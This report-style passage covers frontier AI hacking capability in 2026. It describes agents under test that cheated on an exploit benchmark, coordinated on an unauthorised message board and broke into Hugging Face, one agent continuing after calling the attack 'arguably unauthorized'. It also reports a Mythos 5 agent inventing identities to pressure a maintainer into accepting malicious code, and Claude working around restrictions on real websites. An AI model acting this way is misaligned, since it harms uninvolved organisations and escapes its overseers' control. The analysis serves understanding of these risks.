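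| Best team | Level (2025) | Untested | Behind (2025) | Behind (April 2026) |

For the comparison with typical professionals, the entries for cost and difficulty rest mainly on ARTEMIS. Its cheap version beat half of the ten participants, and its expensive version beat nine. ARTEMIS only matched the participants on breadth, because it found a way into a server that they had all abandoned but missed a flaw that most of them found. The 12-hour task and RAND's follow-up support the entry for speed.

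Models are marked as behind the best individual on difficulty because the best human in the ARTEMIS study beat both versions of ARTEMIS, and the world's best hackers are presumably better still. For the best teams, the speed rating is based on Palisade's easier contest, the breadth rating on NeuroGrid's 36 challenges in nine fields, and the difficulty rating on Include Security's assessment of DEF CON.

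All the entries marked "behind" concern models older than GPT-6.2 Astra, whose original research on Zero Energy suggests that the gap in difficulty has narrowed. Models have also found flaws in real software that human reviewers had missed for years. But the reviewers and models did not work on the same code for the same length of time with the same incentives, so these finds are no substitute for a direct contest with the best human hackers.

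## Vulnerabilities found in real software

When a model finds an unknown flaw in a widely used program, it can't have learned the answer in training, because nobody had published it. Unlike a capture-the-flag task, a real program may have no flaw worth finding, and people have usually already removed the easy ones from popular software. A 20-year-old flaw in such software has survived two decades of human review and automated testing.

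Discoveries in real software show that a model can find flaws, but not how reliably it finds them. Nobody knows how many flaws a program has, so a model that finds ten may have missed ten others or thousands. AI developers publicise their models' successes and say less about the programs in which their models found nothing. Some old flaws have also survived only because nobody looked at that part of the code, so an old flaw was not necessarily hard to find.

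### From a suspected flaw to a fix

After a model reports a flaw, somebody has to confirm that it is real, find out whether an attacker could exploit it, judge how serious it is, and get it fixed. A model can be very good at finding flaws but poor at all of these later steps.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of the model before announcing it. In FFmpeg, a library that many video services use, Mythos found a flaw that could crash the program, but the researchers thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. In Linux, it found several flaws that an attacker could trigger over the internet. After several thousand scans, it had not exploited any of them, because Linux has several layers of protection. It did much better when the attacker already had an ordinary account on the machine, gaining full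 control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four flaws.

This ability to combine flaws worried Anthropic most. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) distinguishes three abilities: finding a flaw, using it to gain a small unauthorized power (such as reading a forbidden part of memory), and combining such powers into a complete attack. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, could find flaws but rarely exploit them. Given flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 in the same experiment, though none of these exploits had to get past the browser's sandbox.

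Fixing a flaw means closing every route to it without breaking anything else. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious, complicated flaws. Both models rarely succeeded, often because they closed only some of the routes or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying mistake. The results suggest that skilled people still have to check the most important repairs, although six difficult flaws are not a typical sample.

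### Big Sleep, the AI Cyber Challenge and XBOW

In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep, an AI agent built by its security researchers and Google DeepMind, had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database program built into a vast number of phones and applications. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release. This was an early sign that a language model could find unknown flaws in important software, although the agent found only one, and the researchers had told it to examine recent changes to the code.

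DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a larger test in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams entered automated systems that had to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs. The systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers, and they repaired 43 of these, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Many of the systems combined language models with older tools, so the results are weaker evidence of what the models can do alone.

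In June 2025, the security company XBOW reached the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, the largest platform through which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. XBOW's AI agent had found the flaws, and its staff checked the reports, about 1,060 in total, before submitting them. Sending many valid reports raises a participant's rank, and an agent can examine far more websites than a person can. XBOW's rank is therefore good evidence of the agent's speed and scale, but it does not show that the agent could find flaws the best human hackers would miss.

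### How Anthropic searched with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not sell it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic also used the model to search open-source software for flaws.

Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave Mythos a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. They ran hundreds of copies and told each to concentrate on a different file, so that the copies wouldn't all find the same flaw. Mythos had first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws, and the researchers started with the highest-rated files. A file that handles data from the internet might get a 5.

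Each copy of Mythos read the code, guessed where a mistake might be and ran the program to test the guess. It then reported either a flaw, with a demonstration, or that it had found nothing. Another copy checked whether the flaw was real and important. Human experts checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the developers. People chose the programs, but in almost every case nobody helped the model between the first instruction and the report.

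The researchers concentrated on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. A standard tool detects these errors reliably, with few false alarms. No such tool exists for mistakes in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets people in without a password. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos found many of those too, but those findings are harder to verify.

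They describe three old flaws in detail.

| Program | Age of the flaw | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system | 27 years | Crash a machine over the internet |
| FreeBSD, an operating system | 17 years | Take full control of a file server over the internet, without a password |
| FFmpeg, a video library | 16 years | Crash the program |

Unusually careful developers had missed the OpenBSD flaw, and people had tested FFmpeg with millions of randomly generated video files without finding its flaw. These flaws are strong evidence that Mythos can notice things that people and older tools have missed. The FreeBSD exploit is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because several protections that would normally have stopped it did not apply to that part of the code.

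Anthropic ran Mythos on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total, and found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, along with several dozen other problems. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be, so the total is a fairer estimate of the cost. At $50 an hour, the rate the Illinois researchers used, $20,000 would pay a human expert for ten weeks, and an expert might have found the flaw in that time.

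Mythos also found and exploited flaws in every major web browser. In one case, the researchers worked with the model to extend its exploit until a web page could take control of a visitor's operating system. Expert help was not always necessary, since Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos for an exploit one evening and found a working one the next morning.

### How many findings held up

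By 22 May, Mythos had reported 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). It rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Human experts, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating. If the same share of all 6,202 deserved that rating, Mythos had found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

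Anthropic's partners had found more than ten thousand other flaws of high or critical severity, mainly in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Outsiders can't check most of the partners' totals, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without publishing what they found (Cornelißen 2026, *Glasswing*).

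Mythos is better at recognising a real flaw than at judging how serious it is. In April Anthropic reported that its contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, but later checks were less favourable. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared flaws rated by both Claude and the people who maintain each open-source project. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%, so the maintainers agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings. Maintainers usually know better than a model whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in practice, though they may also underrate flaws in their own code.

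The results were worse for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received five findings that Mythos had labelled as confirmed. Hours of checking showed that one was a minor vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. curl's developers later rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's new scanning service, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess the other nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). People have studied curl closely for years, so it may have few serious flaws left. The reports still took up its developers' time, and since 26 October they have handled reports of low and medium severity in public.

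The same shortage of human time appears in Anthropic's own figures for 2 November, which Cornelißen compared with VulnCheck's.

| Stage | Findings | Share of all findings |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 37,966 | 100% |
| Checked by outside experts | 6,376 | 17% |
| Sent to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 | 2% |

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, called the results "a staggering failure". It counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, with 4,866 more flaws reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). By VulnCheck's figures, maintainers had fixed 4% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic's figure is 12% because it also counts fixes by maintainers who never replied to its report. VulnCheck has traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, which suggests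 that 217 is too low. Even 12% is a small share, and it excludes the thousands of findings that no maintainer has seen.

Neither figure is much evidence of the findings' quality, because people have not yet checked most of them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described human checking as the bottleneck. Anthropic now sends unchecked reports to projects that ask for them, which speeds up reporting but leaves the checking to the maintainers. Companies repairing their own code have been faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security tool used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws.

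The ledger also marks about 1,650 findings as duplicates, up from two in early September. VulnCheck treats these as wasted effort and suspects that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited in a queue. If so, others had already found more than a fifth of the 7,349 flaws made public in the ledger. That share would be far above RAND's older estimate that outsiders discover 5.7% of zero-days in a year, and keeping a flaw secret would protect users much less than it used to. But some of the duplicates may be flaws that Claude reported twice, so the true overlap could be much smaller.

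### What the totals for 2026 count

Most publicly reported software flaws get a numbered entry, called a CVE, in a shared catalogue. By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150. The monthly number rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures reported in *Google* (Greig, 2026). Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and that the company credited language models for the volume.

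Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching explains most of the increase. Very little of it is directly attributable to Anthropic, which is credited with 442 flaws, about 0.5% of the year's total. Many other researchers and companies are searching with other models, and some of Anthropic's partners may not credit Mythos for what they find.

The doubling does not mean that software became twice as dangerous, because CVEs vary in severity and attackers exploit only a small share of them. A CVE may let a stranger take over a company's servers, or it may crash a program that few people use. Severity scores help only partly. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) argues that organisations also need to know whether attackers are using a flaw, whether the affected machine is exposed, and how much an attack would hurt the business.

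Changes in reporting can raise the total too. In 2024 the Linux developers began assigning their own CVE numbers and gave one to almost any fixed bug that might affect security. This added thousands of entries without making Linux less secure. The total can also rise when a project accepts unchecked reports from a model, or when a company starts publishing flaws it used to fix quietly. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* breaks the counts down by the organisation that reported each flaw, which makes such changes easier to see.

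The totals also count flaws when people report them, which can be decades after programmers created them. OpenBSD's 27-year-old flaw already existed in 2016, but nobody had heard of it. A record year for CVEs could therefore mean that software is getting safer, at least for people who install the fixes.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

AI has also helped people find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who signed a file. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced two findings about 1024-bit RSA keys, which some older systems still use. RSA's security depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its prime factors.

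According to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, DeepMind's AI agents worked with human cryptographers to find less computationally intensive ways to factor 1024-bit RSA keys and forge signatures with them. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that the required computation fell 3.5-fold, but a single forgery still takes four billion queries. At a thousand queries a second, that would take about 46 days. The work gives owners of old systems another reason to replace them, but it would be of little use to an ordinary criminal.

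The result is evidence that AI can speed up the work of people already at the top of their field, but it doesn't show what the agents could have done alone, because experts guided them. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher had similarly used Claude in September to factor an 896-bit RSA number, 16 days after the previous record.

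On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced a more serious discovery. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently discovered that some of the encryption and signature methods used online are weaker than people thought. The problem lies in the mathematics itself, so organisations have to switch to different methods rather than repair individual programs. Both companies plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027 to newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

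The companies have not published how the weaknesses work. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technical officer, called the discovery new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). US agencies said it posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (statement quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Until the companies publish more, outsiders can't judge how practical an attack would be or how much of the work the researchers did themselves.

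### The model or the harness

Some researchers think the model gets too much credit for these discoveries, and the people and software around it too little. Schneier rejects the idea that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic asks people to trust it instead of releasing the details. A cheaper Claude model with a good harness also rivalled Mythos on Booz Allen's simulated network.

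Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, tested how much of a result can come from the harness. They used a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, and wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine planted flaws. Their harness searched the code for suspicious patterns, fed the program specially prepared inputs and used a standard tool to detect memory errors. The model and harness together found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

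In a second test, the model worked without the handmade parts and failed to trigger any of the nine flaws. It pointed to two of the faulty lines but correctly identified the type of flaw in only one. Ordinary programming tools had produced almost all of the nine-out-of-nine result in the first test, so crediting the model with that score would have been badly wrong.

The two results support opposite policies. The nine-out-of-nine result suggests that restricting frontier models will do little to stop skilled attackers, who can build a harness around a small model that anyone can download. Governments would then need to test whole systems instead of models alone. The zero-out-of-nine result suggests that restrictions work well against everyone else, because an attacker with a weak model and no expertise fails.

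Riegler and colleagues accept that restrictions on models may hold back the typical attacker, but argue that governments and organised criminals already have the expertise, and that others can copy a harness once someone publishes it. They would keep the restrictions and add tests of complete systems.

Their experiment is narrow, as they acknowledge. They had improved the harness over five versions using the same nine flaws they scored it on, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do on other software. More importantly, they never tried a larger model, so we can't tell from the study how much a frontier model would have found without the harness.

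Anthropic's comparisons of Mythos with Opus 4.6 show that a better model can replace some of the expertise that a weaker one needs from people. Anthropic gave Mythos a simple harness, and in the Firefox experiment Mythos wrote far more working exploits than Opus 4.6. An outside company had also got Opus 4.6 to exploit the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw, but only with human guidance, which Mythos did not need. Anthropic made these comparisons itself, but XBOW also called Mythos a "significant step up over all existing models" on its test of website exploits.

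Schneier may still be partly right, because his objection is about finding flaws, and the clearest evidence that Mythos is superior is about exploiting them. Mozilla's tenfold increase suggests that Mythos is also better at finding flaws, but Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

A good harness can also help a weaker model find serious flaws. Riegler and colleagues describe AgentFlow, a system that automatically redesigns its own harness. Using an open-weight model, it found ten previously unknown flaws in a major web browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, and two were critical flaws that let an attacker escape the sandbox. The search used 192 processors for seven days, which would cost about $65,000 if each rented for $2 an hour. A government or a rich criminal group could afford that, but an individual probably could not.

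It is also hard to restrict attackers without restricting defenders, because both ask a model for much the same thing. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers to comply. According to Anthropic, the government acted because someone had bypassed the safeguards, essentially by asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. The government lifted the order on 30 June after testing the safeguards.

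Restricting access to a frontier model therefore has the most effect on people who can't build a good harness themselves, and it slows them only until they can get a comparable model elsewhere. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on AISI's expert tasks within about three weeks of Mythos's announcement.

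## Break-ins on live systems during tests

In summer 2026 several AI models under test broke into the computers of organisations that had not agreed to take part, without being told to attack them. Unlike simulated networks, the targets were working systems with real users, and some had staff and software watching for intruders. But nobody designed the incidents as experiments, so they had no fixed starting point and no human team attempting the same attack for comparison.

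### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can write working exploits. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat and inferred that Hugging Face might hold useful files.

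The agents ran on two models. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to be very persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the test. Redwood Research, in an investigation with METR, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face.

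The attack began when one agent found login details for 14 Hugging Face users exposed in a public dataset. With these, the agents could upload data but not control the company's servers. They then found two previously unknown flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets. One let them read secrets from the servers, and the other let them run their own commands. Less than 13 hours after gaining control of part of one server, they had administrator-level access to several clusters, which are groups of servers managed together.

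By the end, the agents had run commands on 41 servers, taken full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data. They had also obtained credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets.

The whole attack used at least three previously unknown flaws. Besides the two at Hugging Face, the agents exploited flaws in Artifactory, a third-party program in OpenAI's test environment. Artifactory's release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws (Willison, 2026), but OpenAI's models found some of these in a later review, so the attack did not use all eight.

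Willison called the attack very sophisticated. The security company Elastic described its path as familiar and noted that existing detection rules, which Elastic sells, watch for such behaviour. The two views are compatible, because finding new flaws in a company's live systems takes skill that few attackers have, but intruders usually collect passwords and move from machine to machine once they are inside.

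### How much help the agents had

No person directed the attack, but OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure what they could do, and had given some of them far larger token budgets than its products offer. The agents also found an unsecured application that a customer of another company, Modal, had left open to the internet, and used it as a base.

The agents helped one another too. According to Greenblatt, one agent found the Hugging Face credentials and later designed the malicious dataset, and within hours hundreds of others were using the same method. Some of the 700 attackers may therefore not have been able to break in alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concluded that by pooling their work, the agents got much further than any one of them might have alone.

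The evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol, the only one of the two models sold to the public, is weaker. One of its agents reproduced an exploit and ran commands on a Hugging Face server, but the company's systems blocked its attempts to gain wider access. Other GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private data with credentials taken from Hugging Face's servers. These intrusions were real, but GPT-5.6 Sol mostly followed a route the research model had opened.

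Most of the agents' 17,600 recorded actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). People also try many things that don't work when they hack, so these failures don't make the agents poor hackers. An agent can follow a failed idea with another almost immediately, while a person tires or runs out of time.

### How Hugging Face noticed

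Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security alerts and discovered the intrusion from connections between several of them. It reported that the agents had spread through several of its clusters over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that it had responded more slowly than it wanted.

Its staff then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from the recorded actions, which took hours instead of the usual days. They first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but these refused much of the work because the records were full of real attack commands. Safeguards meant to stop attackers thus hindered the victim, while the attacking agents had been running with reduced safeguards. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run themselves.

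Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, found the connection the next day and made it public on 21 July.

### Doubts about OpenAI's account

OpenAI's first account was short, and some people suspected the company of exaggerating. Wilkins (2026), in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, described the account as a familiar attempt to manipulate the public with frightening stories. The article quoted John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, who said OpenAI had a habit of proclaiming how dangerous AI is so that investors would hear how powerful it is. As an earlier example, he cited GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019 as too dangerous to release. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives also demanded more details.

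OpenAI could not have invented the story, because Hugging Face had described an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" before it knew that OpenAI was involved. The suspicion was still reasonable, since OpenAI benefits when people think its models are powerful. Hugging Face then published a detailed timeline on 27 July. In late August OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs, based on about 1,300 transcripts. METR and Redwood Research took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

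These reports established that the break-in was real, that agents carried it out without human direction, and that a model OpenAI had never meant to release did most of the work. They also corrected some early coverage. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) had described two agents, but there were two models running as hundreds of agents. Forlini had suggested that the models may not have realised they were doing anything wrong, but OpenAI later published reasoning in which an agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Other agents refused to take part.

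The August reports were also embarrassing for OpenAI, which makes hype a less convincing explanation. According to Fortune, one of the main findings was that OpenAI had not known its agents were hacking Hugging Face. However, METR and Redwood Research studied only the agents' behaviour, almost entirely between 7 and 13 July, and did not check how far the compromise went. The evidence of its extent comes from Hugging Face and OpenAI, which worked together on Hugging Face's timeline.

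### Whether earlier tests had predicted it

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the models' ability should not have surprised anyone. The details would have been hard to predict, but expert assessments and several independent benchmarks had already shown that frontier models could find unknown flaws, exploit them and take over realistic networks. GPT-5.6 Sol had found zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices during Irregular's tests. Both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had consistently taken over AISI's simulated company network.

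Epoch AI's argument is convincing about the separate skills, since the agents at Hugging Face did much the same things models had done in tests. It is less convincing about the attack as a whole, because the research model that led it had no public scores to base a prediction on, and no benchmark had measured what hundreds of agents could do by sharing their discoveries. GPT-5.6 Sol also later failed to take over Zero Energy, so success on easier ranges had not shown that it could defeat every well-protected network on its own.

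The incident still gives some reason to trust the tests, because skills shown on puzzles and simulated networks carried over to a real company. Critics could previously argue that they might not. The higher scores of the later Astra models are therefore more worrying.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the open-source project

Later in July, AISI had its own incident while comparing two cyber ranges. It was using seven models with internet access and without their developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions beyond the limits of the test.

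| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent people files containing malicious code. One recipient was suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

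The agent was trying to solve its assigned challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible without going outside the test, but agents also went outside it in runs where they had the information they needed. AISI could not at first tell to what extent the agent believed its targets were fictional. Telling the model that the target was real did not lower the rate of attacks in a later replay, which AISI described in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

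This is much weaker evidence of hacking ability than the Hugging Face intrusion, because the most serious attempts failed. But it shows that a model can plan an attack on people as well as machines and pursue it over many steps. AISI also warned that several attempts nearly succeeded, and that the outcome depended on somebody being careful.

The table shows how often each model went outside the test, which depends on behaviour as much as skill. A more skilled model that stayed within the rules would score zero, so the table is not a reliable way to rank the models as hackers. The runs also weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

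### Exposed passwords and ordinary websites

On 9 October Anthropic published a review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

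One of the cases required no hacking skill, so such a list cannot serve as a count of successful hacks. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders through a public form on a Philadelphia police website, Fortune reported in October. The tip could have wasted investigators' time.

Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all broken into real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Google had just disclosed that Gemini had breached three companies. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged.

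Such cases are better evidence about models' breadth and persistence, since an agent can search far more public files for passwords than a person would have the patience to read. They provide little evidence about whether models can carry out attacks too difficult for people, because a person who finds a working password can log in just as well. It matters little to an organisation that has left a password exposed whether the intruder could also have found a zero-day.

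### Known successes and uncounted failures

The Hugging Face case alone is enough to show that agents without human direction can break into a working company that has security staff and automated detection. Tests on the ranges without active defenders could not show this. The defenders eventually removed the agents, but only after the agents had taken credentials and private data.

A single success doesn't show how often such an attack would work. The success rate would be 50% if the agents had broken into one of two companies they tried, but 0.5% if they had tried 200. OpenAI reported that its agents had also made a variety of unsuccessful attempts, but it didn't give the total needed to calculate a rate.

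The known cases are also a selected group, because developers mostly decide which incidents to investigate and publish. A break-in that steals credentials is likely to trigger an investigation, while a failed login on an obscure website may never be noticed. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, but misbehaviour includes much besides hacking, so that number doesn't show how many more break-ins there were.

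The test conditions make it hard to apply the results to models sold to the public. OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and harness from its public products. This is more reassuring about accidents than about deliberate misuse, because a criminal would tell the model to attack, and the defence would then depend on the model refusing or filters blocking the request.

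If each of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had used 100 million tokens, AISI's limit per attempt on its ranges, the computing would have cost about $160,000 at the price per token of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. This figure is only an illustration, but most individuals could not afford that much. A repeat might cost far less, because one agent found the way in and hundreds of others only had to copy it.

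## Use by governments and what it could enable

Several governments have been breaking into foreign networks for decades, though no government ordered the break-ins of summer 2026. These governments already employ skilled hackers, so a strong model is useful to them mainly if it removes whatever limits those hackers.

### What has limited state hacking

Stuxnet's makers had to get malicious code into an Iranian enrichment plant with no internet connection, make the centrifuges spin at damaging speeds, and show the staff normal readings while this happened. That took four zero-days and detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment. Saxe, a former contractor for DARPA and the US National Security Agency (NSA), told ChinaTalk that, as he remembered it, Israel and the United States also set up real centrifuges in the Negev desert to test the code. A model like Claude Mythos Preview could make the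 zero-days much cheaper, but it could not provide centrifuges for testing.

Russian hackers attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015 without needing any zero-days. They got into three electricity distributors with phishing emails, spent at least six months learning how the networks worked, then took over the control systems and opened the circuit breakers. Most of this was patient work by skilled people, and AI agents can now do much of it faster.

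The hard part for Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, was staying hidden. In February 2024, US agencies reported that it had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water companies, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. They believed it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. The group mostly used stolen accounts and tools already on the machines, so its activity looked like that of ordinary staff. Models may help less with staying hidden, since they have made little progress at evading detection.

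| Limit | What a strong model changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled operators | One person can supervise many agents | Somebody has to build the harness and check the results |
| Supply of zero-days | Finding and exploiting flaws costs less | Defenders with similar models may fix the flaws first |
| Knowledge of the target | Agents can map networks and read stolen manuals quickly | Some details exist only on disconnected machines or in people's heads |
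| Testing on industrial equipment | Models can help write simulations | Attackers need the real equipment to be sure |
| Fear of exposure or retaliation | Victims may find it harder to identify the attacker | Victims who succeed can still retaliate |

It is unclear how much the leading powers would gain from extra labour. Saxe guessed that perhaps dozens of people carried out Operation Aurora, in which Chinese hackers broke into Google and other US organisations. If teams that small can already run large operations, hundreds of agents may add less than expected. In many settings an official also has to approve each target, which can be the bottleneck. To get the full benefit of a large group of agents, a government would have to approve targets in bulk or let the agents choose them.

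Fear of retaliation depends more on politics than on technology. ChinaTalk's host argued that China and the United States have strong reasons not to shut down each other's hospitals and power plants, because the consequences of getting caught are so severe. Saxe replied that this holds in peacetime, but that countries use their weapons in war.

Attackers also have less to fear if victims cannot tell who attacked them. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. This is plausible, because investigators recognise hacking groups partly by their custom tools and working habits, and groups that run the same model with the same public tools will look more alike. But AI agents also write detailed records of what they do, and several operators have left those records where outsiders could read them.

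### What governments could do with more capacity

Espionage is the most likely use, because governments already do it constantly and it needs no special equipment. An agency with a few hundred hackers has to choose its victims. With AI agents, it could also go after suppliers, local governments and law firms that were not previously worth a week of a hacker's time, and have a model read whatever it stole. The victims might lose a negotiating position or expose their informants without finding out why. The agency's main problem would be that each extra break-in gives somebody another chance to notice its methods.

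Stealing research works the same way, but the thief still has to turn documents into a working product, which can take years and require know-how that nobody wrote down. The weights of an AI model, the numbers that store what it learned in training, are already the finished product. A government that copied them and had enough computers could run the model without its developer's filters or monitoring.

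The size of model files helps defenders somewhat. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which would take about 22 hours to copy over a connection of 100 megabits a second. A developer that limits and monitors its outgoing traffic could stop the copying. Saxe gave little reassurance that developers take such precautions well, describing a "Wild West" feeling among the teams that train and test models under great pressure to release the next one.

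A government can also get some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer collects another model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling US models on an industrial scale since late 2024. If distillation works well enough, stealing the weights may not be worth the risk.

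AI agents could make it practical for governments to gain access to far more systems than Volt Typhoon reached and keep it for use in a crisis. The US water supply, for example, depends on many small facilities. The Foundation for American Innovation argues, in an analysis summarised in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that these facilities become worthwhile targets once attackers can work on many of them at once. Such access does no damage until someone uses it, but a government could then use it to interrupt water or power in many towns on the day a war began.

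So much access is hard to keep secret. Suppose defenders have a 1% chance of discovering any one foothold in a given month. A single foothold then has an 89% chance of lasting a year. But with 100 footholds, the chance that defenders find none in the first month is only 37%. One discovery could expose the rest if the same agents planted them all the same way, as people using the same model tended to do in Yu and colleagues' trial.

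Large-scale sabotage would be the most damaging use. Saxe asked what would have happened if Russia had cut Ukraine's power in a hundred places at once during its invasion. If each outage affected 200,000 people, 20 million would have lost electricity. Agents would help prepare a hundred attacks, but each place may have different equipment, and engineers could still switch to manual control. Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed, intensity and control applies here too. ChinaTalk's host thought military communications might be an easier target, because most have no manual backup.

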